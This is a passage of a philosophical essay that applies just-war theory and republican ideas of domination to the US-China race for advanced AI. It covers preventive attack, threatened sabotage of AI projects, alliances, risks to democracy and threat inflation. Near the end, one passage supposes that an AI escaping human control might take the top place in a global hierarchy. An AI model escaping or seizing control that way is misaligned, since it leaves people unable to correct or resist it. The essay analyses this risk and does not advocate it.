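Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athenian power. Early modern lawyers asked whether such a fear could make a war *just*. Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, argued in 1598 that it could. He held that a ruler with a "just fear" need not wait to be attacked, and he thought Europeans had good reason to resist the Ottoman Empire and Spain, which he accused of seeking dominion over everyone. But even he denied that a state may attack another simply because that state has become too powerful.

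In 1625 Hugo Grotius argued that fear of a neighbour's power does not justify war. He thought that the mere possibility of an attack gives nobody a right to attack, because human life never offers complete security. In his view, a state may attack only if it is sure that its neighbour has both the power and the intention to harm it. If a neighbour builds a fortress on its own land and no agreement forbids it, Grotius thought the worried state should build its own fortress rather than go to war.

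Emer de Vattel took a middle position in 1758. He agreed that a state's growing power alone does not justify war, but he allowed other states to act first if that state had already shown greed or ambition and would not give them guarantees. His main example was the War of the Spanish Succession, which England, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought to keep France from dominating Europe through a Bourbon king in Spain. Looking back, Vattel thought the allies had been too suspicious.

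Immanuel Kant gave two answers to whether a state may attack another for becoming too powerful. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that where no law binds states, weaker states have a right to attack one whose power has grown menacing. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he asks whether a state could openly announce such a policy. He concludes that it could not, because the stronger power would attack first, and that the policy is therefore unjust. The passages are compatible if the right exists only in a lawless condition that states have a duty to leave. Kant's test is a problem for advocates of racing to AI dominance because they publish their argument. A state that announces it must gain a decisive advantage over its rival gives the rival a reason to race harder or to strike.

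### Walzer and the war of 1967

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects preventive war but lets states strike before an attack is imminent if they face a "sufficient threat". A threat is sufficient when the enemy shows a manifest intent to injure, it is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's test is stricter than Vattel's because it depends on what the enemy is doing now, not on how ambitious it has been and how strong it might become. Boasts, insults and the military preparations usual in an arms race do not count, unless the preparations break a limit the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly. His reason is that a state that attacks any earlier kills soldiers who may never have threatened it.

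His example is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt put its forces on maximum alert, moved troops into the Sinai and expelled the UN force there. It then closed the Straits of Tiran, an international waterway, to Israeli ships. On 29 May President Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Jordan and Iraq joined the alliance against Israel within days, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

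Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start a war. But it could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time, so he considers its first strike legitimate. The danger may have been smaller than he suggests, since the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected Israel to win quickly whoever struck first. Still, the case shows the kind of threat Walzer has in mind, with an army in position and a declared aim of destruction.

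China's AI programme does not come close to meeting this test. Waiting may well increase the risk, as advocates of racing say, but China has shown no manifest intent to use AI to attack the United States, and building data centres is ordinary arms-race preparation at most. The American programme doesn't meet the test either. Chinese officials can quote Americans who want dominance, but Walzer would not accept such slogans as grounds for war.

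### Luban's argument from rules

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban agrees with most of Walzer's conclusions but bases them on consequences. He asks what would happen if most states followed a rule that permits war whenever fighting early is better than waiting until an attack is imminent. The rule would have allowed either superpower to attack during the Cold War if it saw an opportunity, and it would allow India and Pakistan to attack each other today.

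Luban's objections apply even to governments that act in good faith. The rule permits too many wars. It also makes war depend on predictions that reasonable people dispute and frightened people make badly. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in five years, and once the war has begun, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Worst of all, the rule makes rivals dangerous to each other. If my rival may attack me because of what I might do, I have a reason to attack first, which gives my rival a better reason to fear me.

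Henry Shue's *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005) develops this last objection, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. When states generally follow a rule against using force first, each can wait fairly safely because the others are likely to wait too. Once preventive attacks are acceptable, waiting becomes dangerous for everyone. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill us whatever we do, since a threat can't make them more hostile. China and the United States do respond to each other, so his argument applies fully to them.

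Dipert (2006) uses game theory simulations to argue against the claim that permitting preventive war would lead to more wars. But a simulation can settle the question only if its players misjudge threats about as often as real governments do, and such misjudgement is one of Luban's main worries.

Luban does make an exception for attacks on a rogue state that is very likely building up its forces for aggression. He identifies rogue states by an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, militarism and a growing ability to threaten others. Hitler's Germany met this description by the mid-1930s. Only the likely victim may use the exception, and only against a threat of armed attack on its people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Luban says, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off its imports.

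In such cases Luban measures imminence by how likely an attack is, not by how soon it will come. He suggests a threshold of perhaps 80 percent, but warns against reaching it by adding up small risks over many years. If an attack has a 10 percent chance each year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 percent after just over 15 years, yet in any given year the rival probably does not intend to attack. For the same reason, a small yearly chance that China will dominate the world does not become an imminent threat just because it adds up to a large chance by 2045.

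### What the target has done

McMahan also thinks the usual requirement that a threat be imminent is too strict. A hostage may act a week before her kidnappers plan to kill her. Similarly, a man who will soon be paralysed may kill an enemy who has made detailed plans to murder him while he is helpless, if the police do not believe him and he has nowhere else to go.

McMahan's main worry about preventive war is that its victims may have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. Suppose doctors find that a five-year-old has genes that make him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer. We might have to keep him away from other people, but this would wrong him and we would owe him compensation. We certainly could not kill him, because unlike the paralysed man's enemy, he has not done anything yet. McMahan would therefore permit a preventive attack only in rare cases, mainly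 when the target has already committed an offence that makes a later attack more likely, or is carrying out a plan to attack.

McMahan thinks Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor was probably such a case. Iraq was still formally at war with Israel, and an official newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". He also relies on his belief that the raid caused no casualties, although most accounts say it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

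An AI project is harder to fit into this scheme. Engineers who train a stronger model commit no offence against another country, and no treaty forbids it. If countries agreed to limit AI, a government that secretly broke the limit would be doing wrong and giving evidence of its intentions, so both McMahan and Walzer would take the threat more seriously. A treaty therefore both slows a race and makes it easier to tell when a state has become a legitimate target of force.

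A country that is behind could argue that the leading country's project already threatens everyone, because that country might lose control of its AI. McMahan holds people liable to attack if they are responsible for an unjust threat, and reckless developers might qualify. Luban would not permit a war on this ground, because he excludes threats that the target does not intend. He warns that a looser rule might let countries attack heavy emitters of greenhouse gases.

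### From racing to striking

A state that races to stop its rival from winning is acting preventively, though it is not at war. A rival that falls behind can use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging or attacking the leader's project. Most advocates of racing would accept that this reasoning justifies racing but deny that it justifies sabotage or attack. They can point out that training a model is not an attack on anyone, and Grotius offers them some support, since he allowed a worried state to build a fortress but not to go to war.

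But an AI race, unlike a fortress, endangers people in other countries. To justify that danger, the argument for racing must assume that fear of a rival's dominance can permit a state to put uninvolved people at grave risk. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, which comes to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a strike on the leader's data centres would kill 100 people and carry a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion, which comes to about 10 million expected deaths. On these invented figures, a principle broad enough to permit the race would more easily permit the strike, which has the same purpose and puts fewer lives at risk.

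An advocate could reply that the attacker intends harm and the racer does not. This difference is real, but it matters less for sabotage that damages equipment and injures nobody.

Another reply is that Chinese dominance would be unjust and American dominance would not. McMahan gives the best answer. People in most countries think that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just, so any principle that permits preventive war must have results we could accept if everyone used it. The Bush administration pointed to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive wars and its hostile language, and critics observed that the same was true of the United States. McMahan's argument allows for moral differences between governments, because a principle can favour the just side in theory and still lead both sides to attack.

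A better reply is that a strike is more likely to cause a nuclear war than the example assumes. If the chance is 10 percent, the strike would kill 100 million people in expectation and is worse than the race. This reply is equally valid whichever country makes it, but peace then depends on the losing side's estimate of the risk of escalation. Levy cites psychological research showing that people take greater risks to avoid losses, so a government that expects to lose everything may not estimate that risk soberly.

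Narrower principles avoid the problem by permitting less to both sides. Luban's exception, for instance, would allow an attack on China only if China were very likely arming for aggression. Anyone who believes this has an argument for war, which is much more than most advocates of racing want. Without that belief, the only remaining ground is fear of a rival's power, which even Gentili thought was not enough to justify war.

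The fear can also lead both sides into a race that they expect to harm them, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this a "suicide region" and doubts that voluntary pauses would help, since pauses do not change the payoffs.

### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when fear of a rival's AI might lead to war. They ask what the approach of AGI would mean for international stability, leaving aside the technical question of whether it is near. Their framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, the downsides of those measures, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The fourth variable also covers leaders who expect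 the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

They apply this framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, repeats this finding. These conclusions are judgements about imagined situations, so "low" is not a measured probability.

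Levy's work suggests one reason for the second finding. Weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones that are pulling ahead, because they would probably lose. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 was an exception. A state with a monopoly on AGI would have a better chance of winning and a great deal to protect. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins first and then offers China a settlement, because the leader may be most tempted to use force when it is supposed to be making that offer.

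Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the RAND study puts the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, other countries can hope to catch up and have less reason to attack. Clark warns that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to strike by telling them how powerful AI may become.

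Rendall and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. They add that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Complacency offers less protection now than it did in 2025. Bessent has said, where Chinese leaders can hear him, that nothing else would matter if China won, which is the belief Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

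### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If preventive attacks are a danger in any race, a government might try to use the threat of them to stop the race. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks, much as Cold War strategists described mutual nuclear deterrence without recommending nuclear war.

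One moral advantage of the proposal over the racing argument is that both sides can accept its principle, which lets each side stop the other from winning but lets neither win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that each side's threats would slow the other down, whereas a race speeds both up. Sabotage without a wider war also has precedents. Barnett and Scher mention American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. But neither Iran nor North Korea was a great power with a large nuclear arsenal, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

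The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is unmistakable. Under this proposal, a state has to act before the event it fears, based on an estimate of its rival's progress. It is therefore threatening a preventive attack, and Shue's objection applies. If each government expects the other to strike on an estimate, each has a reason to hide its work and to strike early.

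Barnett and Scher say a stable arrangement requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, China might see everything the Americans are doing and still react too late.

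The ability to sabotage may not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects could become so resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods that the only remaining threat would be open military attack. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival win and bombing a nuclear power.

This also puts the proposal at odds with the remedy in the RAND study. Burdette and Demelash want governments to make preventive attacks harder by spreading AI development over many protected data centres, but deterrence by sabotage works only if the projects stay vulnerable. A country that protects its data centres becomes safer from attack, but its rival may also think it is getting ready to win. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still prefer resilience. They advise the United States to prepare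 to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. That would weaken the American motive for preventive war, since a state that can survive its rival's success has less need to prevent it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Such restraint is hard to verify, but it is also hard for a saboteur to judge a rival's progress. Inspectors who find something suspicious can also ask for an explanation, while a government that relies on secret intelligence and sabotage has to decide without one.

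## Whether fear of being dominated justifies dominating others

A state that fears a rival's power may go beyond sabotaging or outpacing it and try to become so strong that nobody can threaten it again. If it succeeds, it gains the same power over others that it feared in its rival. Athens did this in the fifth century BC, and its envoys defended the empire in a speech at Sparta in 432, shortly before the Peloponnesian War.

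### Rule or be ruled

In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), Athenian envoys say that Athens did not build its empire by violence. They say the allied cities asked Athens to take command because Sparta was unwilling to finish the war against Persia. Athens acted mainly from fear, according to the envoys, and honour and interest became motives later. In time almost everyone hated the Athenians, some allies revolted, and Sparta grew suspicious. The envoys say that giving up the empire no longer seemed safe, because every city that left would go over to Sparta.

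The Athenians were presumably afraid of Persia at first, but by 432 BC they were afraid of their own subjects and of Sparta, which their power had alarmed. Ruling others had given them new reasons to keep ruling. A country that gained dominance through AI could end up in the same position, even if it had meant to give the power up, because it would by then have frightened everyone else.

In 415 BC the general Alcibiades urged the Athenians to invade Sicily. In Thucydides, he tells them that they cannot decide where their empire should stop, and that if they cease to rule others they will be "in danger of being ruled" themselves. He also promises that the fleet will let the army choose whether to stay or come home. Two years later the Syracusans and their allies destroyed the fleet, and few of the men returned. Athens lost the war in 404, and Sparta installed an oligarchy there. Alcibiades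 was right that Athens might have to obey someone else if it lost its empire, but the expedition he recommended did much to bring that about.

Thomas Hobbes gave the most general form of this reasoning in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*. He imagines people living without a government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others, and anyone who owns something worth taking must expect an attack. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or mastering as many people as possible until no remaining power is strong enough to be a danger. Even people content with what they have must do this, because others enjoy conquest and would eventually overwhelm anyone who only defended himself. He thought kings lived in the same condition, watching one another like gladiators.

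Hobbes's argument for anticipation gives nobody a claim that others ought to accept, although it seems to be just what an advocate of racing to AI dominance needs. Hobbes says that where there is no common power, nothing can be unjust, so anticipation is open to everybody, including the rival and any group of weaker states that combines against the strongest. He also says that fear of death inclines people to peace, and that reason suggests terms on which they could agree.

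Hobbes's argument for peace also relies on equality. Because nobody in his example can stay dominant for long, everybody has a reason to make peace. Step 1 of the racing argument is incompatible with that equality, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from the others and would lose the main reason Hobbes gives for making peace with them. The others can foresee this, so they have a strong reason to stop anyone from winning the race.

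### The security dilemma

Two states can frighten each other even if each arms only to be safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for.

AI may well meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments may each conclude that they are the stronger, because nobody can count AI the way they can count planes or missiles. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons.

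The severity of the dilemma depends on what each side needs to feel safe. Let L be the American lead in months, negative if China is ahead, and suppose that a lead of 24 months is decisive. If each country needs only to keep the other from gaining a decisive lead, the United States needs L to stay above −24 and China needs it to stay below 24. Any value in between satisfies both, including nine months, the largest recent estimate of the American lead. But if each country feels safe only with a decisive lead of its own, the United States needs L to be at least 24 and China needs it to be at most −24, so no value satisfies both, even if both have peaceful intentions.

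The weakness of this answer is that a decisive lead may be far shorter than 24 months. If AI speeds up its own development so much that six months is decisive, L has to stay between −6 and 6. Neither government can measure L that precisely, so each will want a margin for error. A margin of two or three months would still leave the other side safe, but Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would not. The faster AI progresses, the harder it is to keep both countries safe without an agreement on pace.

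### What is wrong with being dominated

Most people who fear Chinese dominance fear what China would do with it. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) object to the power itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the standard example of a slave owner who leaves his slaves alone because he is kind or lazy. They are still not free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, freedom requires protection against what others *could* decide to do, not only luck in what they actually decide.

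The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known living defender of this view. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he defines a power of arbitrary interference as the ability to interfere intentionally in someone's choice without that person's permission or control. Interference includes removing or penalizing an option, deceiving people about their options, manipulating them and bluffing. By his test, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Pettit thinks a benevolent colonial government, which treats people well only because it chooses to, dominates them even if they pass that test in their dealings with one another.

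The same applies to countries. Suppose the United States won the AI race and treated everybody well for fifty years. Brazil's government would still have to consider, before any important decision, whether Washington might object. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) describes how a dominated country, even without being threatened, might drop a plan for free health care and cut public spending instead because it expects the powerful to prefer that. The country also loses its standing, because others have no reason to take its objections seriously, and it may learn not to raise them.

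In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys offer a version of the benign ruler's defence when they ask for praise for respecting justice more than their position compels them to. On Pettit's view, they may deserve the praise and still dominate others. Hendrycks and colleagues write in similar terms that a "strategic monopoly" in AI would leave rivals' fate subject to one state's will. That would be true whatever the state decided to do.

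One difficulty with this theory is that domination can seem to be everywhere. Keith Dowding points out that some group of people could always combine to stop you from doing what you want. If being vulnerable to a possible group is domination, everyone is always dominated, and complaining about it is pointless. One answer, from Frank Lovett, is to count only groups that have already managed to coordinate or are about to. It also helps that domination comes in degrees. The United States could already invade a small neighbour, but it would spend money, damage its alliances and face opposition from other great powers. With a decisive strategic advantage, it could avoid most of these consequences.

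The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that theorists disagree about whether domination is a power or the exercise of one. Someone who takes the second view can say that a benign American winner would dominate nobody. But then a Chinese winner would dominate nobody either until it used its power, and the fear of China becomes a prediction that it would misuse that power. Many people find that prediction plausible, but it needs evidence about what each government would do, not just about what China would be able to do. An advocate defines domination inconsistently if they count China's having the power as domination but count only the abuse of that power as domination when America has it.

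### From fear to a claim

If the wrong is being subject to unchecked power, everyone has the same complaint against it. Americans have reason to object to Chinese dominance, the Chinese to American dominance and Brazilians to both. The fear therefore supports the conclusion that nobody should dominate, but doesn't yet show that the United States should.

Suppose two people who distrust each other find a loaded gun in a locked room. Each may fairly want to keep it from the other. If one of them grabs it and throws the bullets out the window, both are safe. If he keeps it loaded, he has made only himself safe, and the other now has the same fear that justified grabbing it. He might have a good reason to keep holding the gun if he can't unload it, but only until someone they both trust opens the door.

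An advocate may answer that people are allowed to put their own safety first. A parent may save her own child before a stranger's, and a government may give some extra weight to its own citizens. But a parent may not take another child captive to make sure her own is never bullied. Similarly, partiality allows a government to spend more on protecting its own people from domination than on protecting others, but it would take much more to show that the government may dominate others for its people's sake.

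Preventing a rival's dominance is therefore easier to defend than acquiring dominance oneself. Making nuclear forces harder to destroy, protecting model weights from theft and agreeing on limits can all prevent Chinese dominance without creating American dominance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, despite its faults, would also work by prevention.

Some measures protect a nation from domination while also giving it power over others. American export controls are meant to keep China from pulling ahead, but they also let the American government decide from month to month how much computing power China can buy. Refusing to sell one's own goods is not usually interference, but when a whole economy depends on those goods, the power to cut off the supply at will begins to resemble domination as Pettit describes it. A government that wanted only to keep a rival from pulling ahead could state in advance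 what would make it lift the controls, so that nobody could use them for other purposes.

### The same fear in Beijing

Chinese officials have already voiced a fear of domination. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned against AI becoming the preserve of a few nations or companies, though he named no country, according to TechCentral's *Chinese premier takes aim at AI 'monopoly'* (2025). *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said at the same conference a year later that no single nation should dominate AI, and that he objected to countries placing their own security above that of others.

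People outside the government are blunter. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews, *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). He suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit what the United States does with military AI. An analysis published by Fudan University describes how American controls spread from a few critical technologies to chip design, software tools, memory and model training. Its author thinks the aim has shifted under Trump from restricting China's access to contesting global dominance in AI.

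Li, Xi and Gao say that nobody should dominate, which is the conclusion that the fear of domination supports. American advocates have good reason to doubt that they fully mean it. The country that is behind gains most from a rule against dominance, and Gao said in the same speech that Beijing would keep strengthening its own position. The Athenian envoys in Thucydides make this complaint about Sparta, saying that the Spartans took up "the cry of justice" out of calculated interest and that nobody ever let justice stop him from taking what he could get by force.

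They may have been right about the Spartans' motives, but a principle can be sound even if the people who appeal to it are acting out of self-interest. It is more useful to ask whether China would accept limits that also applied to itself, which an American government could find out by offering some. If that government refuses to consider a rule against dominance because the Chinese might be insincere, it will never learn whether they are, and it will confirm the Fudan analysis's account of American aims.

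### Democracies and autocracies

Many Americans will find this too even-handed. The United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, while China has one ruling party that imprisons its critics. If one of them is going to be dominant, surely it matters which.

Someone who must live under one government's power has good reason to prefer a government that can lose an election. Journalists and judges might expose or stop some abuses, and voters might end a bad policy that would otherwise last decades. Amodei has hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the phrase when describing plans for a coalition of democracies to get ahead and then press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime.

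However, American elections give control over the government only to Americans, not to the Chinese, Brazilians or Germans. If the United States won the race, its power over foreigners would be as unchecked as any autocrat's, and its use would depend on whom Americans elected. Athens was a democracy when, in 416 BC, it killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children because the island refused to submit. A government's treatment of its own people is also imperfect evidence of how it treats others, since some dictators leave other countries alone and some democracies have held large empires.

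Pettit's theory gives the democratic side more support than this suggests. He wants every people to be free from domination, but he thinks only states that represent their people have a claim against it. A state can qualify without being fully democratic if it is effective and does not oppress its citizens. Gädeke quotes his remark that it would be "madness" to hail the freedom of an oppressive state as an ideal, since that might license it to murder its own people. He thinks outside control of such a state can even leave its citizens less dominated. If China's government does not represent the Chinese people, American dominance over that government might not wrong anyone.

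Gädeke rejects this, arguing that dominating a state always means dominating its people, whether or not it represents them. If young guerrillas overthrow a brutal dictator in a small country dominated by a far more powerful neighbour, they still can't build a free state unless the neighbour approves or doesn't care. The people have lost their power to remake their own institutions, which matters even more for people under a dictatorship than for people who already control their government.

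The example fits China well. Suppose the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, and ten years later the Chinese overthrew the Communist Party. They would then have a representative government, but the American domination that began as a response to the party would continue, and they would need American consent to end it.

She also makes three objections to the idea that dominating an oppressive state could be justified if it made that state's citizens freer. First, even a dictatorship may act for its citizens in some ways, such as keeping the currency stable, and foreign power may strengthen the local elites who oppress them. Second, it is unclear who should decide whether the benefits are large enough. If the powerful state decides alone, it is already using the unchecked power it was supposed to justify. Third, domination is a lasting relationship, unlike a single intervention,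 so a state cannot dominate another for one good purpose and then stop.

The objection about who decides seems to me the most damaging one for a racing government, since nobody outside that government has a say in judging whether its victory would make the Chinese freer. Gädeke is also right that a good purpose doesn't put a check on power, so the Chinese people would have a complaint against even a benign American winner. But an act can wrong people and still be permissible if the alternative is much worse, and she does not show that domination could never be the lesser evil.

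A simpler problem with using Pettit to defend American dominance is that a decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over every other country, and most of those countries would not be dictatorships. Germany, Japan and Brazil have representative governments, so even on Pettit's view they have a full claim not to be dominated.

### If somebody has to win

A second reply is that it would be best if nobody dominated, but that this outcome isn't available. If superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and somebody will build it, then a state that refuses to win lets another state dominate. On this view, a state may take the advantage if it can't keep everyone from having it, just as the person in the locked room may keep the gun if he can't unload it.

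This is the best argument for seeking dominance, and it would be hard to resist if one power were certain to dominate anyway, because the only choice would then be between a better and a worse dominant power. But that is far from certain, since the two countries may stay closely matched, nuclear deterrence may survive, or they may agree to stop short of dominance. In the invented figures used earlier, an American race reduced the chance of Chinese dominance, but also the chance that nobody would dominate.

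Believing that a nation must dominate or be dominated can help make it true, because governments that believe this will not look for an outcome in which no one dominates. Alcibiades told the Athenians that they had to rule or be ruled, and they did not seriously test whether they could keep what they had and live with Sparta.

Even if the premise is true, it justifies less than most advocates want. It would permit a state to hold dominant power for as long as that was the only way to keep a worse state from holding it, but not to use that power to settle trade disputes or choose other countries' governments. Similarly, a person who holds a gun to keep it from someone else may not use it to demand his wallet. The winner would also have a reason to start looking immediately for ways to share or limit its power, since it never had a claim to the power for its own sake.

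### Power held by an alliance

Some advocates would spread the power across several countries. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to have it, which would at least prevent any single president from using it at will. If members could really block one another, the arrangement would protect each of them from the rest and might also make reckless uses less likely.

That depends on who controls the data centres and the best models. If both are in the United States and American officials can cut off access, the other members may take part in decisions but still depend on the United States. Existing alliances are far from joint control. The American-led Pax Silica, whose members include Japan, Britain, Australia and India, deals with AI supply chains. Ng and Chan report that by July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, had agreed to join China's counterpart, a cooperation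 organisation.

Joint control makes less difference to a country outside the alliance than the members may think. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List hold that a group can be an agent if it has shared aims and procedures for making decisions. An alliance capable of running a superintelligence would have both, so it could dominate outsiders just as a single state could. Disagreement among its members might restrain it, but outsiders could not count on that, and the members would probably disagree least about the rival they had united against.

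An alliance could reduce this problem by giving outsiders some power to contest its decisions, or by admitting any country that accepted its rules. But the more it did so, the less it would resemble a coalition that had won a race. It would have to offer China terms it could accept, and the alliance would then be close to the agreement that many advocates of racing consider unrealistic.

### The winner's own citizens

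All three replies assume that the winning democracy would stay a democracy. Katzke and Futerman list the undermining of liberal democracy as one of the three main risks of a race, because whoever controls a superintelligence that can defeat foreign armies could also defeat any opposition at home. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh that treats the control of superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutions.

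Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak an illegal plan, and workers can strike. The robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner fears in China would remove this check in the United States too. A president who had them, or the head of the project that built them, would depend less on other people's consent, and courts could enforce their rulings only through people willing to obey them.

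*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) explains this danger using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of either side of the corridor, by giving the state far better means of surveillance and control or by making companies or other groups so powerful that the state lost its authority. So a government can't protect its citizens from domination simply by leaving all the AI to private companies, because a company executive could dominate them instead of a president.

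Rapid AI progress makes both dangers worse. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, researcher Tom Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at perhaps 50 percent and says political institutions have no serious strategy for it. Americans elect a president every four years, and a constitutional case can take as long to reach the Supreme Court. If AI compressed decades of change into four years, someone could gain overwhelming power between one election and the next.

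These dangers come partly from superintelligence itself, but a race adds to them because it rewards secrecy and gives officials a reason to put the work under one command. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) argues that centralising the work is also bad strategy. China is already organised to concentrate power, while a democracy's advantage lies in having many independent centres of power, which an authoritarian government cannot copy without losing control. The essay accepts that nobody should give strangers the means to make a pathogen, so the alternative to one secret project need not be complete openness. A lead held by several companies, with outside inspectors and courts able to stop them, threatens Americans less than the same lead held by a single programme.

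The people who control the dominant AI might also lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among countries with a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control might take the top place in it. Philosophers may disagree about whether an AI can dominate people in Pettit's sense, since on his account only an agent can. But the answer would make little difference to the winning state's citizens, who would live at the mercy of a power that their own government had built and that they could neither vote out nor resist.

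## Exaggerated threats in arms races

The arguments for racing, sabotage and seeking dominance all start from a fear of what a rival will do, and governments have often been wrong about that. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Kellogg Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, judge it against how alarmed a disinterested analyst would be. By that standard, an honest estimate that later proves too high is a mistake but not inflation. Both inflation and honest mistakes can start an arms race, so both matter for step 2 of the racing argument, the claim that a rival will gain a decisive advantage unless we gain it first.

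### Why threats grow

States hide their weapons, so their rivals have to guess what they have. Around 1960, when Americans were arguing about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had, the CIA admitted that it did not know and that the Soviets were doing all they could to keep it from finding out. Analysts have a reason to guess high, because missing a real threat can end a career and overstating one rarely does. Military planners also prepare for the worst that a rival could plausibly do, and they can easily start to treat the worst case as the expected one.

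Some of the people who assess a threat also gain from it. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that groups that profit from arms and expansion have strong reasons to organise, while the costs are spread across everyone else. These groups often know more about the threat than the people who might contradict them. They are not necessarily lying, since they may come to believe their own propaganda.

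Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war explains why the press, the legislature and independent experts in a democracy may fail to catch the worst exaggerations. A president controls the intelligence agencies and can release the findings that help his case. Much of the public trusts him over his critics on foreign policy, and after an attack on the country, the opposition fears looking weak.

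An interested party's warning may still be true, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is racing. A disinterested expert would warn of a race 90 percent of the time if the rival were racing and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 82 percent. An arms contractor would give the same warning 95 percent and 80 percent of the time in those two cases, so the contractor's warning should raise your estimate only to about 54 percent. That is still an increase, although people who expose a contractor's motives sometimes write as if the warning should lower the estimate.

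### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began with a reasonable fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in Germany, and the German government controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In 1942, without the Allies knowing, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. After that, German physicists worked mainly on a small reactor.

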